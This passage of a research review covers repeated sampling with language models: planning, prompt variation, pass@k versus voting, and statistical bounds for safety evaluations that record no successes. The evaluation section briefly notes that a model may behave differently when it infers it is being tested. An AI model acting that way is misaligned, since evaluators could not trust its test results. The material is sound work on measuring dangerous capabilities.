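| Qwen3-1.7B | None | 25.4 | 38.9 | 53.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Untrained, 1.7B | 25.2 | 39.5 | 57.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Trained, 1.7B | 27.5 | 41.1 | 62.2 |
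| Qwen3-4B | None | 37.2 | 49.4 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | Untrained, 1.7B | 36.8 | 52.0 | 68.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | Untrained, 4B | 31.6 | 49.8 | 66.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | Trained, 1.7B | 42.1 | 54.7 | 70.0 |

Planning can therefore still help models that already reason before answering, although o1-mini hardly benefited. The drop in pass@1 varied greatly. For Qwen3-4B, the smaller untrained planner lowered pass@1 by 0.4 points and raised pass@64 by 3.3, while the larger one lowered pass@1 by 5.6 points and raised pass@64 by only 1.1.

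Wu, Bai and colleagues trained the better planners with reinforcement learning, rewarding a set of outlines if any of the four resulting solutions was correct. Training raised pass@1 as well as pass@64, so the gain did not come only from more varied attempts. In the 1.7B tests, the untrained planner produced more distinct kinds of solution than the trained one but solved fewer problems, so an operator needs plans that are likely to work as well as different.

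GPT-5-mini sorted the outlines and solutions into clusters to count the different kinds of solution. The number of outline clusters had a rank correlation of 0.59 with pass@4, compared with 0.32 for the number of solution clusters. Solutions followed their outlines only about 70 percent of the time. A model often began with its outline, then switched to another strategy when it got stuck, which weakens the link between plan and outcome.

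Listing more outlines at once soon stopped helping. With the total fixed at 64 attempts, pass@64 was highest with four outlines per list for the 1.7B model and eight for the 4B model.

*Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training* (2026) changes the training data instead. Training on solutions that use different strategies improved performance under repeated sampling in competitive programming. In principle, the model can then vary its approach without a separate planning step.

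### Plans in a search that uses test results

Planning can also guide a search in which later attempts use the results of earlier ones. *SFS* (Light, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents such a method for programming, called Scattered Forest Search. It starts with several programs and runs them on tests that the model wrote. The model then uses the results to describe in words different directions for improvement, and each new program follows one of them. The search also records which directions have worked and includes this record in later prompts.

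Light and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on HumanEval, with ten programs per problem:

| Method | Problems solved by any of the ten programs (%) |
|---|---|
| Plain repeated sampling | 75.6 |
| Repeated revision of one program | 83.1 |
| Full Scattered Forest Search | 89.0 |
| Without varied directions | 78.1 |
| Without several starting programs | 86.3 |
| Without shared notes | 86.3 |

Removing the varied directions, which Light and colleagues call scattering, lowered the share of the 164 problems solved by 10.9 points, or about 18 problems. On problems that the first program failed, the average number of programs needed to find a solution rose from 5.1 to 8.8. These attempts aren't independent, because each revision depends on earlier test results. A direction can also help by repairing a particular error rather than introducing a new approach, so the drop does not measure the value of diversity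 alone. Scattering also includes varied instructions for the starting programs, and varying these instructions helped even in plain repeated sampling.

*Controlled Self-Evolution for Algorithmic Code Optimization* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses varied plans to start an evolutionary search, which repeatedly modifies and combines programs. The model first lists distinct strategies, such as a greedy algorithm or dynamic programming, and writes a program for each. With GPT-5 writing Python and a budget of 30 programs per task, removing this step lowered a score for efficient use of memory over time from 68.1 to 63.8 percent. This is evidence that varied starting points help a search find more efficient programs. It doesn't show that they make unsolved tasks solvable, because Hu and colleagues measured efficiency only on tasks that the model had already solved in one attempt.

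### Comparing methods at equal cost

In the PlanSearch experiments, the method generated an average of 1,428 tokens per program, almost six times the 244 that plain sampling generated. Generating 200 programs with PlanSearch therefore takes as many tokens as about 1,170 plain attempts.

Wang and colleagues found that PlanSearch became more effective than plain sampling once the model generated about 10,000 tokens per problem, enough for roughly seven PlanSearch programs or 41 plain ones. Their count excludes input tokens. PlanSearch resends the problem and its observations with many requests, so the break-even point would probably be higher on a service that charges for input.

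A PlanSearch attempt uses about six times as many tokens as a plain one, so on a task with a low success rate it has to be about six times as likely to succeed to be worth using. For example, 1,170 plain attempts solve a task with probability 0.69 if each has a 0.001 chance of success. For the same tokens, 200 planned attempts solve it with probability 0.63 if planning raises that chance to 0.005, and 0.87 if planning raises it to 0.01. When plain attempts already succeed more than a sixth of the time, planning can't raise the success rate sixfold, and a few extra plain attempts usually solve the task anyway. PlanSearch is therefore most useful when the model's usual approach almost always fails.

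Planning adds proportionally less computation for reasoning models because their solutions are much longer. Wu, Bai and colleagues allowed up to 10,000 tokens per solution and used each short list of outlines for four solutions. On the AIME problems, Qwen3-1.7B with the trained planner matched the pass@64 of plain sampling with 67 percent less computation at test time. That figure excludes the 240 rounds of reinforcement learning used to train the planner, which the savings would offset only over many problems.

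## Varying the prompt, with one success and one failure

Instead of asking for a plan, an operator can change the prompt between attempts, for example by giving the model a new role or suggesting a new method. Varied prompts helped in one study, which counted a task as solved if any attempt was right, but not in another, which took a majority vote.

### Roles, instructions and a nonsense poem

In *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025, published in conference proceedings in 2026), Wang, Chen and colleagues added text from a varied pool to the prompt before each attempt. In one test, GPT-4o-mini made 100 attempts at each MBPP programming problem. The added text was a role such as "innovator", an instruction about how to write the code, or lines from Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem "Jabberwocky". The last column gives the average similarity between two programs for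 the same problem, based on the terms they use.

| Added text | Problems solved (%) | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.1 | 0.215 |
| Role | 82.6 | 0.206 |
| Instruction | 89.9 | 0.163 |
| Jabberwocky | 81.6 | 0.217 |

Changing the prompt with the poem did not increase the variety of the programs or the number of problems solved. Instructions increased both, using about as many output tokens as plain sampling.

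### When a mix of prompts helps

Wang, Chen and colleagues give two conditions for a gain. The prompts must differ in how often they fail on the same task. They measure this by μ, a lower bound on the average distance between a prompt's log failure probability and the mean over prompts. Each prompt must also remain faithful to the question. If an operator used any one of them for all N attempts, it should leave at most 1 + ε times as many tasks unsolved as the original prompt. The guaranteed improvement then grows in proportion to

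μ²N / (1 + ε)

The argument builds on the advantage, described in the background section, of drawing a fresh setting for each attempt over sharing one setting across all attempts. If no prompt is much worse than the original when used for every attempt, and the prompts differ enough, then drawing a new prompt for each attempt should also beat using the original every time.

However, the exact bound in the paper is too strong. Suppose the original prompt never solves any task, and another prompt solves each task half the time. The bound implies that a random mix of the two never fails, but two attempts would both fail with probability 0.75², or about 0.56.

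The earlier example of two configurations with opposite strengths also shows the trade-off. Splitting ten attempts evenly between them raised the average share of tasks solved from 37.3 to 43.8 percent. If the configurations are two prompts and the alternative's success rates are 30 percent lower than the original's, at 0.7 and 7 percent instead of 1 and 10, the even split still solves more tasks than the original prompt alone, at 38.4 percent. If the alternative's rates are half the original's, the split solves 34.4 percent, and the original prompt alone does better.

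### How relevant the added text should be

To test the trade-off, Wang, Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini make 40 attempts per task with five kinds of added text. These were, from least to most similar to the question, baking tips, general advice on studying or problem-solving, ideas for solving the task, a rephrasing of the question, and an exact copy of it. Success rose with similarity up to the solution ideas, then fell. Baking tips and exact copies did not improve success and sometimes reduced it.

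The paper's explanation is that irrelevant text lowers the quality of each attempt, while near-copies of the question hardly change what the model does. But the five kinds of text differ in more than relevance. Solution ideas also contain useful content, like the plans in PlanSearch, so they could help even without adding variety. Rephrasing did better in the paper's HumanEval tests, where the best rephrasing method raised GPT-4o-mini's pass@10 by 8.5 percent and translating the question into Chinese and back raised it by 5.7 percent.

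### Results by task

In the main experiments, GPT-4o-mini attempted each task 100 times at T = 0.6, using solution ideas from itself, from GPT-3.5-turbo, or from a pool of four models that included both. The table gives the percentage of tasks it solved at least once.

| Benchmark | Tasks | No ideas | Own ideas | GPT-3.5-turbo's ideas | Four models' ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (reasoning) | 200 | 78.5 | 83.5 | 80.0 | 87.0 |
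| MATH | 100 | 73.0 | 76.0 | 74.0 | 79.0 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 90.9 | 93.3 | 92.1 | 95.1 |

The four-model pool solved 17 more tasks on MMLU-Pro, 6 more on MATH and 7 more on HumanEval. Its attempts were the least alike on every benchmark. The MMLU-Pro gain is the hardest to interpret because the questions are multiple choice. A model guessing at random among ten options would almost certainly be right at least once in 100 attempts, so spreading answers over more options raises the score even if the reasoning gets no better.

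Some of the pool's advantage may come from the other models' added knowledge. A separate HumanEval test is better evidence that variety itself matters. GPT-3.5-turbo supplied 1, 50 or 100 different ideas per problem, and GPT-4o-mini solved more problems with more ideas. With a single idea, every attempt depends on whether that idea is sound.

Trying higher temperatures did not remove the small advantage of varied prompts. Wang, Chen and colleagues tested five temperatures from 0 to 1.4 on HumanEval. The best result with instructions was 2.6 percent above the best result with plain sampling, a lead of about four problems. The best result with GPT-3.5-turbo's ideas was 1.3 percent above plain sampling's best, or about two problems, the same percentage lead as at T = 0.6.

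Gains were smaller for stronger models, and Wang, Chen and colleagues advise using varied prompts sparingly with them. But stronger models also had fewer problems left to solve. With ideas from four models, three sizes of Qwen2.5 each solved at least half of the HumanEval problems they had been missing. The number of unsolved problems fell from 15 to 6 for the 7B version, from 9 to 4 for the 32B version and from 6 to 3 for the 72B version.

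### Eight votes on olympiad problems

In *Model Capability Dominates*, Nitarach (2026) tested varied prompts under majority voting. The experiments were entries to AIMO 3, a competition with 50 problems at International Mathematical Olympiad level, all with whole-number answers. Each entry had five hours on one GPU. In the standard setup, the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b made eight attempts per problem at T = 1 and could run Python code as it worked. The system stopped once four attempts agreed and gave more weight to attempts with low token entropy.

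Nitarach expected attempts with the same prompt to repeat the same mistakes, and tried to prevent this by giving some of the eight attempts a different strategy. The strategies were to start from small cases, work backwards from the constraints on the answer, or classify the problem and recall standard techniques.

| Prompts for the eight attempts | Temperature | Score out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 original | 1 | 39.3 (mean) |
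| 5 original, 1 of each alternative | 1 | 40 |
| 3 original, 2 small cases, 2 backwards, 1 classify | 1 | 40 |
| 2 of each | 1 | 38 |
| 8 small cases | 1 | 37 |
| 8 backwards | 1 | 39 |
| 8 classify | 1 | 36 |
| 8 original | 0.5 | 38 |
| 2 of each | 0.5 | 36 |

In more than 23 experiments, which also covered other models, no change reliably beat the original setup. A prompt that told the model to start with code scored 41, but two repeats scored 38 and 34. Nitarach puts the effect of prompt changes at about 2 points. Changing the model had a larger effect. The smaller gpt-oss-20b scored 35, 28 and 30 with eight attempts, about 8 points below the larger model's mean.

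Nitarach's explanation is that sampling at T = 1 had already decorrelated the errors, so varied prompts could add little, and the alternative prompts were weaker, which lowered accuracy. The critical test was at T = 0.5, where sampling produces less variety and varied prompts should help most. The even mix still scored two points below the original prompt.

### What 50 problems can show

Nearly every configuration ran only once. The baseline scores ranged from 34 to 42 with a standard deviation of 1.7, so two runs of an identical system typically differ by about two points. The result at T = 0.5 is also a two-point difference between two single runs. The scores of 40, 40 and 38 don't establish Nitarach's claim that more diversity steadily lowers performance. Reliably detecting a true gain of two points would take about ten runs of a mix.

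The paper counts 21 baseline runs, but its submission log lists only 18. The three extra scores are 40, 40 and 38, which match the scores of the three mixes at T = 1. The baseline mean is 39.3 with or without them, and the mixes also average 39.3. The data show no effect of mixing, but they can't rule out an effect of up to about two points in either direction.

The claim that the alternative prompts were weaker has better support. Seven runs that used a single alternative strategy throughout averaged 37.7. If mixing had no benefit of its own, the three mixes should score roughly the weighted averages of their prompts' scores, which are 38.6, 38.2 and 37.8. They scored about one point higher on average. This difference is within the noise, but it is also what we would expect if variety made up for some of the lost accuracy.

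*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found a similar drawback for one of four models. The researchers asked each model for either one strategy or several on 80 mathematics problems. Claude solved eight problems only when asked for one strategy and one problem only when asked for several, even though any correct strategy counted. The other three models showed no clear difference.

The gap between the two gpt-oss models is too large to be noise, but Nitarach tested the prompt mixes only on gpt-oss-120b, so the study can't show whether they would have helped a weaker model.

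### A correlation estimate that is always negative

Nitarach also estimated the correlation between attempts at each problem. If v of N attempts are right and p = v/N, the estimate is

[v(v − 1) / (N(N − 1)) − p²] / (p(1 − p))

All 19 values were negative, but they reflect only the number of attempts, N. The formula simplifies to −1/(N − 1) whatever the value of v, so with eight attempts it gives −0.143 whether one attempt was right or seven were. The values therefore don't support Nitarach's conclusion that there was no correlation left for varied prompts to remove.

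A simpler reason to expect no correlation is that attempts with the same prompt and settings are independent given the task, at both T = 0.5 and T = 1. Temperature changes how often the model gives each possible answer, and the result of a vote depends on those frequencies.

### Correlated runs and dominant wrong answers

Bay and Yearick describe two easily confused limits, one of which is what they call the correlation ceiling, a limit of 1/ρ on the effective sample size. Nitarach applies the formula for effective sample size to votes, but the formula doesn't determine whether a vote is right.

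Voting is limited by the modal ceiling, the share of tasks where the model's most common answer is correct. As the number of attempts grows, the vote on each task settles on that answer, so voting accuracy can't stay above the ceiling. Pass@k has no such limit because it needs the correct answer only once.

To see how the limits differ, suppose a single attempt at a task is right 40 percent of the time. In the first row of the table, attempts are independent and all wrong attempts give the same answer. In the second row, attempts are also independent, but the mistakes are spread evenly over six wrong answers. In the last row, the attempts in a run are completely correlated, so either all are right or all give the same wrong answer. Ties are broken at random.

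| Case | Vote of 3 (%) | Vote of very many (%) | pass@3 (%) | pass@k, very large k (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dominant mistake | 35 | 0 | 78 | 100 |
| Scattered mistakes | 47 | 100 | 78 | 100 |
| Correlated run | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

Repeating a long run shows whether errors come from correlated attempts or from a dominant mistake. The correlated system is right in 40 percent of runs, while a dominant mistake is the most common answer in almost every run. Attempts can be correlated when an operator draws one plan or prompt at random and uses it for the whole run. Drawing a new one for each attempt removes that correlation, but it corrects a dominant mistake only if the new prompts change which answer is most common.

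Bay and Yearick measured the gap between voting and pass@k in the small Llama model's log of 256 attempts per problem. The right answer appeared at least once for 88 percent of the problems, but the vote was right for only 45 percent and hardly improved after about 64 attempts. Success rates drifted so little between sessions that correlated runs can't explain the gap. The model was right more than half the time on only 20 percent of the problems. For the other 25 percent that the vote got right, the right answer won without a majority because the mistakes were scattered across different answers.

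### How both studies can be right

The same mix of prompts can raise pass@k but make voting less accurate. Suppose that on one task the original prompt gives the right answer 45 percent of the time and a particular wrong answer 35 percent of the time, while an alternative prompt gives those same answers 20 and 60 percent of the time. On another task, the original prompt is never right, the alternative is right 10 percent of the time, and the same wrong answer dominates under both.

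Eight attempts with the original prompt solve 50 percent of these two tasks on average, and four attempts with each prompt solve 65 percent. But in a vote over many attempts, the original prompt gets the first task right, while an even mix of the two prompts gets neither right. On the first task, the mix gives the right answer 32.5 percent of the time and the wrong one 47.5 percent of the time.

Wang, Chen and colleagues found this difference in their own data, where varied prompts no longer gave a consistent improvement under majority voting on MATH. *GuidedSampling* (2025), which steers attempts towards different solutions, improved pass@k but beat ordinary sampling under majority voting in only four of eight settings. On MATH, it lowered a small Llama model's voting accuracy from 50.4 to 43.4 percent and raised a small Qwen model's from 51.2 to 64.2 percent.

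Varying the prompt can help a vote when different prompts lead to different mistakes. Suppose one prompt is right 40 percent of the time and makes mistake A 50 percent of the time, while another is right 30 percent of the time and makes mistake B 50 percent of the time. In a large vote using either prompt alone, the mistake wins. An even mix of the two produces the right answer 35 percent of the time and each mistake 25 percent of the time, so the right answer wins, even though the mix is right less often than the better prompt.

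*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) reports that using twelve prompts to check different aspects of a proof gave more accurate judgments than using the best single prompt twelve times. Merging the twelve into one prompt did no better than a basic prompt, so keeping the checks separate mattered.

The two main studies also used very different models. GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, while gpt-oss-120b reasons at length, can run code and can try several approaches within one attempt. gpt-oss-120b also had little room to improve with many attempts, since the competition's hosts estimated its pass@20 at about 45.5 of 50 problems and its pass@100 at about 49.

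Nitarach attributes the gap between pass@20 and the voting scores to right answers that lost the vote. But the vote used only eight attempts, so some of those answers may not have been among them. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) used the same number of attempts for both measures. Three open reasoning models made 16 attempts at each of 150 competition problems. The vote was right in 78.4 percent of cases, and the right answer appeared at least once in 87.7 percent. When the vote was wrong, the right answer was among the attempts 43 percent of the time. A better way of choosing among the attempts could fix at most those cases, and the others need attempts that produce new answers.

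Ma and Zhang also had each model write eight programs to solve the problem. They replaced the voted answer only when at least six programs agreed on a different one. This corrected 2.6 errors per 100 cases and introduced none. Under the same rule, eight more attempts at ordinary reasoning rarely changed the answer. So a different method can help even when the operator needs a single final answer, at least if the system overrides the vote only when the new attempts largely agree.

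Whether varied prompts generally raise the modal ceiling is still unknown. Bay and Yearick predict that settings with less concentrated answers will raise it, and propose testing this with at least 200 problems and 256 attempts per problem under each setting. The examples above show that the prediction may not hold, because a mix of prompts can also spread votes away from the right answer.

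## What a run of failed attempts shows under fixed settings

Safety evaluators often test whether a model can do something dangerous, such as write an exploit for a software flaw, and see all n attempts fail. These failures put an upper bound on the model's success rate, but only on that task and under the settings used. Evaluators who then argue that the model lacks the capability are making a broader claim.

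### An upper bound from zero successes

If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, all n fail with probability (1 − p)^n. A run of failures would be surprising if p were high, so the evaluator can reject every value of p that makes the run less than 5 percent likely. The highest value that survives satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives a 95 percent upper bound of

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

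The natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, so for large n the bound is about 3/n. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three, and Kaur credits it to a 1983 medical paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

| Failures | Upper bound (%) | 3/n (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9 | 30 |
| 100 | 2.95 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 0.30 | 0.3 |

These are one-sided bounds. A two-sided 95 percent interval for 0 successes in 100 attempts has an upper limit of 3.6 percent, so a report should state which kind it uses.

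Zero successes in 100 attempts can't rule out a success rate of 2.95 percent at 95 percent confidence, and at that rate another hundred attempts would include at least one success with probability 0.95. An evaluator may be worried about a person who can make a hundred attempts and check each one. Showing with 95 percent confidence that this person has at most a 10 percent chance of succeeding even once takes about 2,840 failures without a success, or 28 times as many attempts as the person would make.

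*Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) recommends treating the success rates of attacks on AI systems as estimates of an underlying quantity instead of comparing the raw numbers. When a model succeeds in 0 of 100 attempts, that quantity is its success rate on one task with one prompt, temperature and truncation rule. The upper bound on that rate applies only to that combination.

At T = 0, a hundred identical runs provide only as much evidence as one run, though a reader may take "0 of 100" as the result of a broad search. Outputs at T = 0 are not always identical in practice, so an evaluator should count the different answers.

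### One task at two temperatures

Suppose a model's success rate on a dangerous task is 0.1 percent at T = 0.2 and 2 percent at T = 0.8. The probability that 100 attempts all fail is then 0.90 at the lower temperature and 0.13 at the higher one. An evaluator who used T = 0.2 would probably report that the model can't do the task, and one who used T = 0.8 would probably report that it can.

More attempts at the wrong temperature can make the report more misleading. A thousand attempts at T = 0.2 have a 0.37 probability of all failing. If they do, the upper bound on the success rate is 0.30 percent. That bound is correct for T = 0.2, but the success rate at T = 0.8 is nearly seven times as high as the bound. The evaluator needs 149 attempts at T = 0.8 for a 95 percent chance of at least one success, and 2,995 at T = 0.2.

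Kaur measures how much a clean result should change an evaluator's belief by dividing the probability of the result if the model is dangerous by its probability if the model is safe. If the dangerous model has the success rates above and the safe model never succeeds, the ratio for a hundred failures is 0.90 at T = 0.2 and 0.13 at T = 0.8. An evaluator who began with even odds should still give the model a 48 percent chance of being dangerous after a hundred failures at T = 0.2, but only 12 percent at T = 0.8.

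Truncation is a more extreme case when it removes a token that every solution needs. The bound then falls towards zero as n grows, even though the model could succeed without truncation.

### Twenty-five failures at each of four settings

An evaluator who doesn't know the best setting can spread the attempts. Suppose 25 attempts fail at each of four settings, whose success rates are p₁ to p₄. The probability of this result is

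[(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)]^25

A geometric mean never exceeds an arithmetic mean, so the product in brackets is at most (1 − p̄)^4, where p̄ is the average of the four success rates. The whole expression is therefore at most (1 − p̄)^100. If p̄ were above 2.95 percent, a hundred failures would have a probability below 0.05. This is the same bound that a hundred failures at one setting would place on that setting's success rate.

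The success rate at the best setting could be much higher than the average. Its upper bound is highest when the rates at the other three settings are zero. The probability that every attempt fails is then (1 − p)^25, where p is the success rate at the best setting, and the 95 percent upper bound on p is 1 − 0.05^(1/25), or 11.3 percent.

A claim that the model can't do a task requires a bound on its success rate at the best setting, because someone who wants the model to succeed can look for that setting and keep using it. The average success rate across the four settings matters only to someone who picks among them at random.

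| Failures | Bound on the average of four rates (%) | Bound on the best of four rates (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 at one setting, none tried at the others | 75.7 | 100 |
| 25 at each setting | 2.95 | 11.3 |
| 100 at each setting | 0.75 | 2.95 |

With n attempts split equally over s settings, the bound on the best rate is about 3s/n. Testing four settings instead of one therefore takes four times as many attempts to get the same bound. An uneven split gives a looser bound, since the setting with the fewest attempts determines it.

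Spreading attempts across temperatures can still be the better choice when the aim is to find a capability. In the example with two temperatures, a hundred attempts split evenly between them all fail with probability 0.35. If an evaluator instead picked one of the two at random for all hundred attempts, the probability of seeing no success would be 0.52. Getting it down to 0.13 would require already knowing that T = 0.8 was better. One way to learn this is to try several temperatures on easier tasks of the same kind, where the model sometimes succeeds. These tasks are an imperfect guide because harder tasks often do best at somewhat higher temperatures.

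The bound of 11.3 percent covers only the four tested settings. For temperature, this limit may matter little, because measured profiles mostly rise and fall gradually, so a few temperatures can represent the range between them. Prompts have no such order. If an evaluator tries a hundred prompts once each and every attempt fails, the bound on the average success rate is 2.95 percent, but the bound on the best prompt's rate is 95 percent. No number of failures on tested prompts can bound the success rate of an untried one.

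### Failures pooled over tasks and prompt families

Most safety tests pool results from many prompts. If an evaluator makes the same number of attempts with each prompt on a fixed list, the inequality above bounds the average success rate on that list. But evaluators usually want to generalise to all requests of a certain kind, and similar prompts provide less evidence for this than unrelated ones. Kaur points out that many benchmark prompts come from a modest number of templates and paraphrases, so outcomes for related prompts are correlated.

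The usual correction is to divide the number of prompts by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is now the number of prompts per family and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. With 25 prompts per family and a ρ of only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 100 prompts provide about as much information as 29 independent ones.

Because the effective sample size is only an approximation about variance, the 29 shouldn't go into the formula for the upper bound. Kaur recommends the beta-binomial instead, here with one success rate per family. If the beta distribution has parameters a and b, the mean rate is a/(a + b), and ρ is 1/(a + b + 1). All m prompts in one family fail with probability

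b/(a + b) × (b + 1)/(a + b + 1) × … × (b + m − 1)/(a + b + m − 1)

For four families, the upper bound is the mean rate at which this product, raised to the fourth power, equals 0.05. The table compares the two methods for 100 failures, one on each of 25 prompts per family.

| ρ within a family | Effective sample size | Bound from the beta-binomial (%) | Bound from the effective sample size (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
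| 0 | 100 | 2.95 | 2.95 |
| 0.1 | 29 | 6.0 | 9.7 |
| 0.5 | 7.7 | 18.8 | 32.3 |
| 1 | 4 | 52.7 | 52.7 |

The two methods agree when prompts in a family are independent and when they always have the same outcome. Between these extremes, the effective sample size gives a bound that is too high in this example. Ignoring the families is a more serious error, since even a ρ of 0.1 doubles the beta-binomial bound.

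The evaluator can't estimate the correlation ρ from a run with no successes, because the outcomes don't vary. They must either estimate it from other data, such as results from easier tasks or from a model that sometimes succeeds, or assume a high value to be safe.

An expert who sends a model a hundred prompts, each based on the replies to earlier ones, has made one trial by Kaur's count. A second independent trial would require starting over with another person or random seed and no shared information. If all hundred prompts fail, an evaluator who treats them as independent will report an upper bound of 2.95 percent, but a single failed trial supports only an upper bound of 95 percent on how often such a series of prompts succeeds.

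### Testing the test

Failures are strong evidence that a model lacks a capability only if the same procedure would have succeeded on a model that has it. Kaur proposes measuring this with a positive control, a reference model known to be capable. Suppose a red-teaming campaign, in which experts try to make a model produce harmful output, succeeds against 90 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of acceptably safe ones. One failed campaign then multiplies the odds that the model is safe by nine, because the campaign fails against 90 percent of safe models and 10 percent of dangerous ones. If the campaign instead succeeds against 85 percent of safe models, a failure multiplies the odds by only 1.5.

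The evaluator therefore has to know how often the procedure succeeds against acceptable models as well as against dangerous ones. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build reference models but almost never report how often their procedures succeed on them.

A positive control would catch the kind of mistake in sampling settings shown in the two-temperature example. If the reference model also fails nearly every time at T = 0.2, a hundred failures by the model under test are weak evidence that it lacks the capability. But different models do best at different temperatures, so settings that suit the reference model could still hide the capability in another. Kaur also mentions that a model may behave differently when it infers that someone is testing it. The reference model's success rate would then overstate the test's sensitivity.

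If an evaluator can reproduce a success and rule out a lucky guess or a grading error, the model has the capability under at least one setting, however many other attempts failed. Kaur argues that failures can't give comparably strong evidence that a model is incapable under every procedure, because a model may have a capability and almost never show it.

### What published evaluations report

Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 reports the temperature and number of attempts for a safety test. As Kaur describes it, the test used 328 prompts and sampled five responses to each at T = 1. In four cases, a response was judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. Counted by prompt, 4 in 328 gives a 95 percent interval of 0.33 to 3.09 percent.

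That interval doesn't apply to single responses. The model wrote 1,640 of them, but the card counts flagged prompts, not harmful responses. The rate per response could be anywhere from 0.24 percent, if one response per flagged prompt was harmful, to 1.2 percent, if all five were. In one of the four cases, the card reports that the attack worked in about half of the sampled responses. Publishing the number of harmful responses for each prompt would have given the exact rate.

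Kaur also made a preliminary review of nine public documents about models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials. None reported how strongly outcomes depended on one another, which readers need to know to correct for families of similar prompts.

This is weak evidence about current practice, because eight of the nine documents date from before 2025 and the latest, the system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, is from May 2025. The review also doesn't report how many documents state the temperature, the truncation rule or the number of different prompts. It therefore can't show whether 2026 system cards state these settings.

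Kaur also considers the evaluation programmes of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and METR, an organisation that tests models' capabilities, along with Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Kaur judges that all three focus more on whether results carry over to new kinds of prompt than on whether there are enough trials. This judgment concerns their general approach and doesn't show which sampling settings their reports state.

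Kaur's proposed reporting template has entries for the number of trials, the number of successes, the responses per prompt, the correlation within families and the results on a positive control. It has no separate entry for temperature or truncation, although Kaur notes that the sampling protocol affects the measured rate. A claim that a model can't do a task also needs those settings and the number of failures under each. Without them, a reader can't tell whether "0 of 100" means a bound of 2.95 percent on the best setting tested, a bound of 11.3 percent, or one answer repeated a hundred times.

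### Which models let users set the temperature

Many evaluators can no longer vary the temperature because companies increasingly fix it for reasoning models, at least in the programming interfaces (APIs) that outside users rely on. The table summarises the companies' documentation. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* and *Using GPT-5.4* tie the temperature setting to reasoning effort, which controls how much a model reasons before it answers. Some models allow users to set reasoning effort to "none".

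| Models | Can API users change the temperature? |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning effort set to "none" |
| GPT-5.4, GPT-5.2 | Only with reasoning effort set to "none" |
| GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano | No |
| Claude Opus 4.7 and later models, including Opus 5 | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Yes |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Not in thinking mode |

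The same limits apply to nucleus sampling in OpenAI's models and in Claude Opus 4.7 and later. Anthropic's *Migration guide* recommends guiding these Claude models through prompts instead. Anthropic's *Release notes* warn that old code that sets the temperature can also cause an error on Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model from October 2026. The table's entry for Claude Sonnet 4.6 is based on a passage about watermarks in the same notes, which mentions requests with a non-default temperature.

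When the goal is to show that a model can't do a task, controlling the temperature isn't worth turning off reasoning. A model that fails a hundred times without reasoning may succeed with it, and a person trying to misuse the model would presumably leave reasoning on.

According to DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode*, setting the temperature in thinking mode has no effect and causes no error. An evaluator who requested 25 attempts at each of four temperatures would therefore have made 100 attempts at one temperature. If all of them failed, the evaluator would report a bound of 11.3 percent on the best of the four temperatures, but the failures would support a bound of 2.95 percent on one temperature and no bound on the other three. Repeating a request at T = 0 can reveal the problem, because the answers will vary much more than they should.

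The English version of DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* lists nucleus sampling among the settings that have no effect in thinking mode, but the Chinese version says this depends on the model. In thinking mode, DeepSeek Flash accepts top-p values from 0.95 to 1 and treats anything lower as 0.95. V4 Pro ignores the user's value in that mode and uses 0.95 when the model can call tools and 1 otherwise. An evaluator may therefore be sampling from a truncated distribution without having chosen to.

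When the temperature is fixed, evaluators can still vary the reasoning effort, the prompt or the plan, and the bound depends on how they do it. If each attempt uses a new prompt drawn at random from the same source, the whole procedure acts as a single setting, and a hundred failures give an upper bound of 2.95 percent on its success rate. If the evaluator draws only five plans and makes 20 attempts with each, and the plan alone decides the outcome, the hundred failures count as five and the bound rises to 45 percent.

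A fixed temperature is less of a problem when the inability claim concerns only people who use the model through the same interface, since they can't change the temperature either. It matters more when the claim also covers people who can run the model themselves and choose any temperature. These include the developer's staff, anyone who steals the weights, and the public if the developer releases them. Failures at the interface's fixed temperature put no bound on how often the model would succeed at another.
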